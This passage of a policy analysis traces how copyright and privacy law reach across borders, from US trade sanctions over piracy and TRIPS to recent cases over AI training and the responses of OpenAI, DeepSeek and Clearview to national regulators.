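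Washington also carried out its threat against Thailand. A dispute over a copyright bill helped bring down the Thai cabinet in April 1988, and the government missed an American deadline that December. The United States cut $165 million of Thailand's GSP benefits in January 1989, but Thailand didn't pass a new copyright law until 1994. The penalty may have been too small, and the bill was very unpopular with Thai voters and politicians.

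### How the industries counted pirated copies

Nearly all the figures on piracy come from the industries that wanted sanctions. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA) collected them from its member associations, which used different methods. For software, the industry group BSA estimated how many programs people had installed, subtracted the number sold legally and counted the rest as pirated.

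Suppose a country's computers have 400 programs installed and shops have sold 240. The other 160 are pirated, so the piracy rate is 40%. If each program costs $100, the pirated copies are worth $16,000. But if only a quarter of the people using them would have paid full price, the software companies have lost $4,000. The rate also depends heavily on the number of installed programs, which nobody can count directly.

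IFPI, which represents record companies, instead valued pirated discs at the prices pirates charged. It warned that the result was not an estimate of the industry's losses, which it thought were probably far greater. The film industry changed its method in 2006, according to IIPA, so figures from before and after that year aren't comparable.

The best-known American estimate of losses from all foreign infringement, between $43 billion and $61 billion a year, came from a 1988 study by the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The commission surveyed American companies, which had good reason to guess high because their answers might influence trade policy. In 1992 the Senate Finance Committee heard a similar figure and the claim that ending piracy would eliminate most of the American trade deficit. This claim assumes that foreigners would have paid for nearly everything they copied.

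Piracy rates are still useful for rough comparisons between countries in the same year if the method is the same, but they are much less useful for measuring the effect of one law.

### How TRIPS joined copyright to trade

The United States also wanted a general rule so that it would not have to threaten each country separately. It got one in April 1994 with TRIPS, an intellectual property agreement that every member of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) had to accept. To get the WTO's lower tariffs, a country now had to restrict its printers' copying of foreign books.

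TRIPS requires members to follow the main rules of the Berne Convention, except those on authors' moral rights, and adds protection for software and databases. It also requires working court procedures, border measures and criminal penalties, which Berne had not specified in detail. Rich countries had until 1996 to comply, developing countries until 2000 and the poorest until 2006. Members have since extended the deadline for the poorest countries several times. By 2004, IIPA counted at least 100 countries that had reformed their copyright laws since the agreement, though it partly credited American pressure.

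A government that thinks another has broken the agreement must first ask for talks. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel to rule. The losing government gets a reasonable period to change its law, and if it doesn't, the winner may ask permission to raise tariffs enough to match the harm. The threat is the same as under Section 301, but a neutral panel has to decide first. The system weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body had too few judges left to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing.

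TRIPS didn't end American pressure. WTO members promise not to punish each other for breaching TRIPS without using the WTO's dispute procedure, but USTR's *Background on Special 301* explains that Congress changed the law in 1994 so that USTR could list even countries that complied with TRIPS.

### What the panel on China refused to find

China joined the WTO in December 2001. In April 2007 the United States brought a complaint there about how China enforced intellectual property rights. The United States made three main claims, and a WTO panel ruled on them in January 2009.

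The most important claim concerned criminal law. Chinese prosecutors could generally charge a copyright pirate only if he had at least 500 copies or had done a certain amount of business. The United States argued that this gave pirates a safe harbour, since a shop with 499 discs would escape prosecution. But TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for deliberate piracy "on a commercial scale", and the panel decided that this depends on what is normal for a particular product in a particular market, so 500 copies might be a tiny amount for one product and a large business for another. The United States had not produced enough evidence about Chinese markets, so the panel neither found that the thresholds broke the agreement nor approved them.

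The United States also objected that Chinese customs could auction seized counterfeits after removing the false brand. It won only a narrow point about imported goods, because the relevant TRIPS rule doesn't cover exports, and nearly everything Chinese customs had seized was being exported. This was a large gap for controlling offshore copying, because TRIPS let customs officers in the exporting country treat counterfeits more leniently than those in the importing country.

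The third claim succeeded because the panel found that China had broken the Berne rules by denying copyright to works that its censors banned. China changed its copyright law in February 2010, almost three years after the complaint.

The panel also stressed that it had not been asked to measure how much piracy there was in China. A complaint about the amount of piracy is difficult to bring under TRIPS, because the agreement doesn't require a government to devote a larger share of its police and courts to intellectual property than to other kinds of law. A country can therefore comply even if most of the discs in its shops are pirated.

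### Quick laws and slow changes in practice

| Country | First threat or demand | New law or agreement | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | November 1985 | Law passed after 14 months | Pirated discs on open sale in 2000; 36% of software pirated in 2008 |
| South Korea | November 1985 | Law in force after 20 months | Priority watch list in 2000; 43% of software pirated in 2008 |
| Taiwan | April 1992 | Law passed after about 1 month | Book trade cleared its stock by 1994; disc piracy rose until 2000; 39% of software pirated in 2008 |
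| China | April 1991 | First agreement after 9 months | Export factories closed after 5 years; about 80% of software pirated in 2008 |

The software piracy rates are BSA estimates published in IIPA (2009) and, for China, in a separate IIPA table. Taiwan's short time is a little misleading because the United States had been pressing it since the 1980s and the bill already existed.

A government can change its law with one vote, and foreigners can read the result. To reduce copying, it also has to keep police, prosecutors and judges enforcing that law for years, even though most of the victims are abroad and the customers are its own citizens. Practice changed fastest among businesses that officials could easily find, such as Taiwanese publishers and Chinese disc factories. A leading AI developer is at least as easy for its own government to find, but people who run downloaded models at home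 are harder to find, much like the customers of a disc stall.

Few countries could threaten trade sanctions against the states where foreign AI developers work. The United States could threaten Taiwan or Singapore because it bought so much from them and they had little to threaten it with in return.

### Did copying fall because countries had works to protect?

Another explanation is that these countries would have strengthened copyright anyway once their own industries needed it, as the United States did in 1891. Singapore offers the best evidence for this. According to Ng-Loy, the government passed a law against pirated records in 1968 to protect three new record companies in one industrial park. The law minister told parliament that Singapore had no intention of joining the copyright conventions, because they benefited rich countries. By 1985 the government wanted a software industry,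 and in March it announced that it would revise its copyright law, eight months before the first GSP talks.

Singapore's motive differed slightly from America's in 1891. Singapore depended heavily on multinational companies and still imported more intellectual property than it exported, so it wanted to persuade foreign owners to bring their work there. It kept the law after losing its GSP benefits, which suggests that this motive was real, though repealing the law would have invited new sanctions.

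The threats still affected the timing and content of the new laws. Singapore's trade ministry said it had sped up its bill because of the American review and added changes the Americans had asked for. The ministry had a motive to say this, because it was trying to prove that Washington had broken a bargain, but the documents it published support its account. Korean officials had also been drafting a law before the investigation, and in July 1985 they expected to join a copyright convention within three or four years. Korea joined in 1987. Taiwan's legislators passed their bill in a month after delaying it for eighteen months.

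Local interests seem to explain more than American threats do about how far copying fell. China, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all faced threats, and China faced the largest, but its software piracy rate in 2008 was about twice that of the other three. Those three had more companies with something to protect. They were also much richer, so more people could afford legal copies, and the figures don't separate these two causes. Singapore's copyright industries grew 8.9% a year from 1986 to 2001, against 7.6% for the whole economy, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. That doesn't show whether local interests drove enforcement, because the new law may have helped these industries grow, or their growth may have made the government keener to enforce it.

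A country's interest in copyright can also weaken again. Singapore adopted a broad exception for AI training in 2021. In its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026), IIPA asked the US government to put Singapore back on the watch list, and the exception was among its main complaints.

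## Can a law at home reach training done abroad?

Singapore's exception for AI training worries publishers and record companies elsewhere because their own countries' copyright laws do not apply to training done in Singapore. Copyright owners have therefore looked for something that a court or regulator in their own country could act on, such as the finished model, its sale or its answers.

### The law of the place of copying

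Under the Berne Convention, a novelist in London in effect holds a separate copyright in each member country, and each country's law covers the copying done there. Training abroad therefore falls under the copyright law of the country where it takes place, even if the developer later releases the model in Europe, as MLex explains.

Suppose a developer copies a British photograph onto a German server while assembling a dataset, then onto a server in Virginia while training a model. The model later shows a near-copy to a user in Leeds. German law covers the first copy, American law the second and British law the third. In a real case about the first kind of copying, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a public dataset. A Hamburg court applied German law and ruled in 2024 that an exception for scientific research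 allowed the download.

A court can hear a case under another country's law. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court let Lucasfilm sue a British maker of *Star Wars* helmets in England for infringing its American copyright. By the same reasoning, an English judge could hear a claim against a London developer for copying done in Virginia. But the judge would have to apply American law, including the fair use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

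Developers can easily choose a permissive country for training. A Paris printer who wanted the benefit of Belgian law had to set up presses in Brussels, but a developer in London can leave its engineers where they are and rent computers in Japan or Singapore for as long as the training takes. The copyright owner may not know where the training took place, and without that she can't decide which law to sue under.

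### Getty's claim about training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, faced this problem in the leading British case. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model makes pictures from written descriptions, in London. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs from the internet to train the model.

Stability was a British company, so Getty did not struggle to find someone to accept legal papers, as Greece had with Clearview, but British law might not cover what Stability had done. Stability said the training had taken place on computers in the United States and asked the High Court to dismiss the training claim without a trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused in December 2023 because evidence of work done in Britain might still emerge.

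According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the trial in June 2025 that there was no such evidence, and it abandoned the claim. It also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced. Stability had by then blocked the prompts Getty had used to produce its examples, so Getty had little left to ask the court for. Getty's claim about the copying of its database depended on these two claims and fell with them.

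The court therefore never decided whether training like Stability's would be lawful in Britain. The judge insisted that her order make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. A developer that trains in Britain can't rely on the case to show that its training is lawful.

### Treating a model as an illegal import

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an illegal article. British law makes people liable for certain dealings in infringing goods even if they did not make them. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* calls this liability for "downstream dealings". Importing an "infringing copy" for business infringes copyright if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing.

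Under UK law, the test for an imported article is whether making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. A Brussels reprint of a Dickens novel would fail this test even though its printer had broken no Belgian law. The Copyright Act 1911 already contained a similar test, and the bans of 1739 and 1842 served the same purpose by prohibiting foreign reprints directly.

Getty applied the test to Stable Diffusion in four steps:

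1. The model's weights are an article.
2. Stability brought them into Britain by letting people there download them.
3. Making the weights involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy.

The High Court decided *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, as Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* notes, so importers can't escape the law by replacing discs with downloads. But she rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy, because she found that they neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs.

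Suppose a dictionary's editors photocopied a thousand novels without permission to study how writers use each word. The photocopies infringe copyright, but the finished dictionary contains none of the novels. On the High Court's reasoning, a shop could import that dictionary into Britain, but not one that reprinted whole chapters as examples.

The file sizes support the finding for most pictures. An early version of Stable Diffusion learned from about two billion images, and its weights took up about four gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per image, which is too little to hold a photograph. Researchers have nevertheless recovered near-copies of some images that appeared many times in the training data, so a model can store a few works without storing them all. Getty did not base its case on such examples.

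The judge also drew on an older case about chips that let people play copied PlayStation games. In that case, the court had treated a console's memory as an infringing copy only while the memory held the game. Training on the photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never held the photographs themselves.

### The appeal

Getty responds that the statute's test depends on how someone made the article, not on what it contains. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that Getty argues a thing can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody has made an actual copy. The phrase counts against Getty, since most readers would expect an infringing copy to be a copy. In Getty's favour, the import test refers to the "making" of the article, and making Stable Diffusion did involve copying.

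In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. She refused Stability permission to challenge a narrower ruling that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in November 2026, with the music industry intervening. The appeal does not include the training claim, which Getty abandoned, and it will not address every UK question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

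If Getty wins, training abroad will no longer protect a developer whose weights enter Britain. World IP Review reported during the trial that such a ruling could limit the supply of foreign-trained models to British users, and that declarations about training might become important. An importer would want proof that the developer had permission to use its data, much as French customs officers once demanded certificates for Belgian books.

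But an import rule applies only when something is imported. A developer that keeps its weights in Virginia and sends only answers to Leeds imports no article into Britain, at least in the ordinary sense. A victory for Getty would therefore matter most to open-weight developers and to firms that run foreign models in British data centres. The largest American developers mostly sell access to models they host themselves, and they could respond by keeping the weights off British servers.

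In the almost four years since Getty sued, Stability has replaced the versions of Stable Diffusion in the original claim several times. The copyright claims seem to have changed the model's behaviour only through the blocked prompts. That change concerned its outputs and came before any judgment.

### The EU's condition of sale

The EU tries to avoid the import problem by regulating developers' conduct when they enter its market. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting opt-outs.

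These opt-outs come from a 2019 directive on copyright. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large collections. The exception doesn't apply if the owner has opted out, as a newspaper might through instructions to web crawlers on its site. The AI Act's duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

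The dispute is about where the duty applies. Suppose a newspaper in Lyon opts out, but a developer's crawler in Texas copies its articles. Recital 106 of the AI Act says that providers should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they do the copying. Its stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere. On this reading, the developer must leave the newspaper's articles out of its training data, at least for any model it sells in the EU.

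Quintais thinks a recital can't do this. Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law, and the Court of Justice has long held that they have no binding force of their own. The binding text refers to EU copyright law, which doesn't cover copying in Texas. The developer there has broken no EU copyright rule, so its policy for complying with those rules needn't mention the copying. MLex reports that he thinks the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

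Supporters of the recital can reply that Article 53 doesn't extend copyright. A toy importer must show that a Chinese factory used safe paint, even though EU law doesn't govern the factory. In the same way, the EU can refuse a model whose developer ignored opt-outs without declaring that the developer infringed copyright in Texas. The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning when it allowed the EU to count airline emissions outside its airspace.

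The airline case is weaker support than it first appears, because the emissions law itself stated which flights counted, while the AI Act mentions foreign training only in a recital. A condition of sale that could force a developer to retrain a model worth billions should be stated in the article that creates it. But Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and a duty limited to copying inside Europe would require very little more of American and Chinese developers. A court could reasonably choose either reading, and none has ruled on the question yet.

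Even the wider reading would give the newspaper less than a copyright claim would. The newspaper could complain to the AI Office, which might fine the developer, but it would receive none of the money. It would have to sue under American law to get damages for the copying in Texas.

### Song lyrics inside a model

A copyright owner can avoid most of these difficulties if the weights contain the work, because copying the weights onto a computer in Munich copies the work in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model.

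GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, relied on this idea when it sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court gave its judgment on 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty ruling, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. GEMA had shown that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce much of the lyrics, and the court inferred that the models had memorised them. It held that this was a form of copying, even though the lyrics existed only as values spread across the weights, because the chatbot could turn them back into readable text.

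OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare data for analysis, but ruled that it does not cover the lasting storage of whole lyrics in a model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that appeared in answers, rejecting the argument that the users who typed the requests had produced them.

The English and German rulings rest on different evidence, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Getty did not argue that the finished weights stored its photographs, while GEMA showed that the model had output lyrics nearly word for word. An English judge who saw similar evidence might also find an infringing copy. The courts do differ in emphasis, since the Munich judges were more willing to treat a pattern of numbers as a copy if a computer can recover the work from it.

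A rule based on memorisation applies to few works. Models tend to memorise songs, famous poems and widely copied news stories because these appear many times in training data. An obscure novel that appears once in the data will usually leave no recoverable text, so GEMA's victory does not help its author. Developers can also train models to memorise less, or filter lyrics out of answers. Filtering would deal with the infringing answers but, on the Munich court's reasoning, would leave an infringing copy in the weights.

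The judgment comes from a court of first instance, and judges elsewhere in Germany don't have to follow it.

### A Hungarian website against Google

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of EU copyright law for all 27 member states. Its first case on generative AI began with Like Company, a Hungarian company that runs a news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. The summary included a 25-metre pool that the article didn't mention, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

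Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Budapest over its chatbot's use of articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on an EU right that lets press publishers control how online services use their publications, and claimed no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, said the request left the facts unclear and urged the judges to be cautious.

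Before the judges decide, an advocate general, a senior lawyer at the court, proposes an answer. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He said that nothing suggested Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and that the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which doesn't include training.

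Szpunar still discussed training, including training outside the EU, in case the judges wanted guidance, but he warned that some of these views were provisional. If the judges follow his main advice, they won't decide whether EU law can apply to training abroad, so a ruling in this case probably won't settle the argument over recital 106.

He concluded that training involves copying protected works, but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, arguing that training itself isn't copying because it records statistical patterns rather than protected expression. They accept that more evidence about the technical steps would help. Their argument is more convincing for adjusting the weights than for preparing the dataset, which normally requires a developer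 to download and store the works.

Szpunar's view of the exception also makes the argument about territory matter less. Even if EU law applied to a data centre in Texas, it would generally allow training on works the developer could lawfully access, unless their owners had opted out. The wider reading of recital 106 would help the newspaper in Lyon, which did opt out, but not a blogger who had never heard of the opt-out procedure.

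Szpunar's view of the chatbot's answers was more favourable to publishers. When Gemini gets a question, it searches the web and bases its reply on the pages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He considered that the EU can regulate this use without breaching the territorial principle. That seems right, since the service answers people in Europe, wherever the model was trained.

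In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union proposed that a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to repeat. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them.

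Like Company may still lose. As Rijo reports, Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe, since Gemini made up much of it. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall have implicitly agreed to this use.

The judges don't have to follow the opinion. Hannes Snellman expects their decision in 2027, more than three years after the first of the disputed answers.

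The table sets out how firmly each of these rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| The law of the country where copying takes place governs it | Settled starting point |
| Developers selling general-purpose models in the EU need a copyright policy | Binding on new models; the AI Office can enforce it |
| That policy must cover training outside the EU | Stated in a recital; disputed |
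| Weights that store no works can still be an infringing copy in Britain | Rejected by the High Court; under appeal |
| Weights that have memorised lyrics are a copy of them | Held by one German regional court |
| A chatbot's answers can infringe the EU press publishers' right | Proposed by an advocate general; not binding |

### Borrowing a rule from patent law

Another proposal, modelled on the protection of patented processes, would change the law so that owners no longer had to find a copy in the weights. Suppose a company has a British patent on a way of making a dye, and a factory abroad uses the method where no patent covers it. The factory has done nothing wrong at home, but TRIPS requires Britain to let the patent owner stop imports of dye obtained directly by that process. Germany had such a rule by 1891, when its chemical firms faced competition from Switzerland, where they couldn't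 patent chemical processes.

A copyright version would treat training as the process and the model as its product. If the training would have infringed copyright in Britain, copyright owners could object to the model's sale or use in Britain. Getty would no longer have to show that the weights were a copy. If the law also covered access from Britain to models hosted abroad, it would apply to developers that keep their weights in Virginia.

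Patent law has long used this rule, and governments accepted it by treaty, which weakens the objection that it would impose one country's choices on another. But the treaty covers only patents, so a state that applied the idea to copyright would be acting alone. Shemtov, who opposes extending British copyright to foreign training, would presumably object for the same reasons to a rule that did so through the product.

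Patent courts have also had to decide whether information counts as the product of a patented process. In 2003 an American appeals court considered research data that Bayer had allegedly obtained abroad with another company's patented method. It held that the rule covered manufactured goods, not information. In 2012, however, Germany's highest civil court accepted that encoded video data could be the direct product of a patented process. Courts could treat model weights either way, so a new law would have to mention them expressly.

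The word "directly" would also be hard to apply. English judges ask whether a product has lost its identity through later steps. In a 1990s case about compact discs, the Court of Appeal held that discs pressed from a master were too far removed from a patented process used to make the master. A British company that fine-tunes an American model, or trains a small model on its answers, might similarly argue that its own model is too far removed from the American training. If courts accepted that argument, developers could avoid the rule by adding another step, but rejecting it might extend liability to every later model for years.

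The largest difficulty is the number of owners. An importer of dye can search a public register for the few patents that might matter. Copyright needs no registration, so there is no complete register to search, and a model may have learned from two billion works. If each owner could block the sale of the model, a single photographer could keep it out of the whole country. Limiting owners to money would prevent that, but most would get very little. Suppose a model earns £50 million a year in Britain and a court divides all of it equally among two billion works, which comes to 2.5 pence each. A novelist with six books would get 15 pence, and an agency with ten million photographs would get £250,000.

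A payment rule would therefore work best through collecting societies such as GEMA, which can gather many small claims and negotiate with developers. Developers would also have to disclose what they had trained on, since owners can't claim payment if they don't know their works were used.

TRIPS partly addresses the problem of proof. For process patents, courts must in some circumstances presume that an identical product was made by the patented process unless the maker shows otherwise. A copyright law could likewise presume that a developer had used a work that was freely available online unless the developer's records showed otherwise. Developers with good records could easily answer such a claim, and others would have a reason to start keeping them, even in a data centre that no British court can inspect.

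## How foreign AI developers have responded to national rules

Courts have not yet settled how far copyright law applies to models trained abroad. Privacy and consumer regulators have moved faster, and since 2022 their orders to several foreign AI developers have had visible results. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Clearview all lacked a recognised base in the EU when European regulators first acted against them, but they responded very differently.

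### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the authority was concerned about the fault, the legal basis for using personal data, the poor information given to users and the lack of an age check.

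The Garante could threaten a fine under the GDPR, but OpenAI had very few assets in Europe to seize. The greater threat to OpenAI was that other regulators would copy the ban. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy almost immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that by 7 April OpenAI had offered to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order.

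The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training and let people object, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to let people correct false statements about them, or have the data erased if correction was impossible. Italian users had to declare that they were adults. The deadline was 30 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

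OpenAI applied some of the changes outside Italy. Italian users had to declare their age, but users throughout the EU got a new form to object to training, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe. On 25 April OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it may have planned this before the Italian order.

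None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model. The Garante told the company to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead, a change a lawyer could make by editing a document. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, and the Garante later found that it had not done so.

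### What happened to the fine

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign. OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later the court annulled the whole decision.

The court held that the case should have moved to Dublin once Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main European establishment. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has that establishment. The recognition came on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante formally began its case. PPC Land notes that other European regulators had already sent their files to Dublin. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

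A foreign developer that opens a European office gives regulators a local entity they can act against, but it can also influence which regulator oversees it. As of March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The temporary ban led to changes in the service within four weeks, while the fine had produced no payment after three years.

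### DeepSeek's two answers to Italy

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and it soon overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed the app from Italian app stores.

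The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) confirmed that the DeepSeek app was no longer available but found that people in Italy could still use the website. The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. It could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but DeepSeek had no premises outside China.

DeepSeek made concessions slowly. Two weeks after Italy's ban, it added a section to its privacy policy telling Europeans that its servers were in China. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that it appointed an EU representative only when Greek regulators compelled it to, in late May, about four months after the ban. It continued to collect Europeans' data and store it in China, and the Italian ban was still in force a year later.

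On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores. When DeepSeek did not, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as unlawful (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). Google refused to remove them, and Apple had not answered by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

Her legal argument may have been weak. She accused DeepSeek of transferring data to China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires for such transfers. Christakis points out that the EU's own guidelines do not treat it as a transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek still had other duties under the GDPR, but Apple and Google had a reason to doubt the claim she sent them.

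### Why South Korea got more from DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began examining DeepSeek soon after the app appeared, and advised the company to suspend the service while fixing its privacy problems. DeepSeek agreed, and from the evening of 15 February 2025 the app could not be downloaded from South Korean app stores. Existing users could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*.

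The commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

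DeepSeek also added an age check and let users keep their prompts out of training. It published a Korean-language privacy policy with a section on Korean law. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension. By then, the commission had not verified that Volcano had deleted the prompts it had received, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

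The Korean section of DeepSeek's privacy policy applied only to Koreans, but by early 2026 the policy also offered EU users the training opt-out.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) calls this pattern "selective engagement" and attributes it partly to the Korean commission's greater leverage. The commission had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so a developer that ignored it had reason to expect a more serious penalty than a fine that would go uncollected.

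But the two sets of demands also differed. South Korea let DeepSeek keep sending data to China as long as the company told users and allowed them to refuse. Several European regulators objected to the data being stored in China, and DeepSeek might have had to run separate servers in Europe to satisfy them. DeepSeek may therefore have cooperated more in Korea because complying was easier there, as well as because it feared the regulator.

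A second Italian case supports this explanation. In April 2025 Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened a consumer protection case against DeepSeek. The authority said the company did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek had told another Italian authority in January that it was not in the Italian market, but it attended a hearing in the AGCM case in September and offered to change its service.

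According to AGCM (2025), DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian and a full translation of its terms of use. Italy's competition authority made these promises binding in December 2025. If DeepSeek breaks them, it could face a fine of up to €10 million and, for repeated breaches, a suspension of business for up to 30 days. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirms that the warnings were in place by 30 April 2026, less than 13 months after the case began. The French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind the NOVA AI chatbot service agreed to similar warnings.

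DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations through better filtering of training data and changes to later training. This is a rare case of a national regulator obtaining a binding promise about training done in another country, and any improvement would reach users everywhere. But the promise included no target for the reduction, and nearly every developer was already trying to reduce hallucinations.

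Christakis reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while regulatory pressure was greatest, and that the company had large market shares in China, Russia and several other countries under Western sanctions. The growth figure is worldwide and starts from a very low base, so regulators may still have reduced DeepSeek's use in Europe. But it shows that DeepSeek, like the Brussels printers whom France shut out, could lose customers in one market and keep growing elsewhere.

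### Clearview kept collecting faces

Clearview wanted only photographs from Europe and left its European fines unpaid. When France fined it in 2022, its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had no clients or premises there and that EU privacy law did not cover it. The Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

Regulators' follow-up measures fared no better. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* notes that France imposed an extra penalty because Clearview had not obeyed its order to delete data. In 2025 Biometric Update reported that Italians' data was still on the company's servers. When Privacy International wrote about its complaints, it described a database of more than 10 billion faces. Clearview was advertising more than 50 billion photographs by September 2024 and more than 60 billion by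 October 2025. Those totals are worldwide, but they give no sign that the European orders slowed the collection.

Clearview contested the British fine, but the October 2025 ruling against it settled only jurisdiction. The remaining issues went back to a lower tribunal, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Even if Clearview loses its current appeal, judges will still have to decide whether the fine should stand.

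Clearview behaved differently when an American court could enforce an order against it. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in Illinois in May 2020 under a state law on biometric data. Two years later Clearview settled and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States. Four EU regulators with larger penalties could not get it to delete their residents' photographs.

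### European posts in American training data

Ireland's data protection regulator has changed what data two American companies used to train their models. Both had subsidiaries in Dublin and wanted to train on what Europeans had posted on the companies' platforms.

In June 2024, after intensive discussions with the regulator, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adults using Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The regulator imposed no fine. Meta resumed in May 2025 after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and adding technical measures such as removing identifying details. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the regulator's intervention delayed the training by almost a year and changed its terms.

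In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the country's High Court for an urgent order against X, formerly Twitter. X had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The case ended in September, when X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed data. X agreed so quickly because the regulator could take its Irish subsidiary to a local court.

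Both changes covered only European posts, so the companies could keep using Americans' posts. The regulator also had an unusual advantage in these cases because Meta and X knew which accounts were European. A developer that collects text from the open web usually can't tell whose data it has.

### Products that reached Europe late

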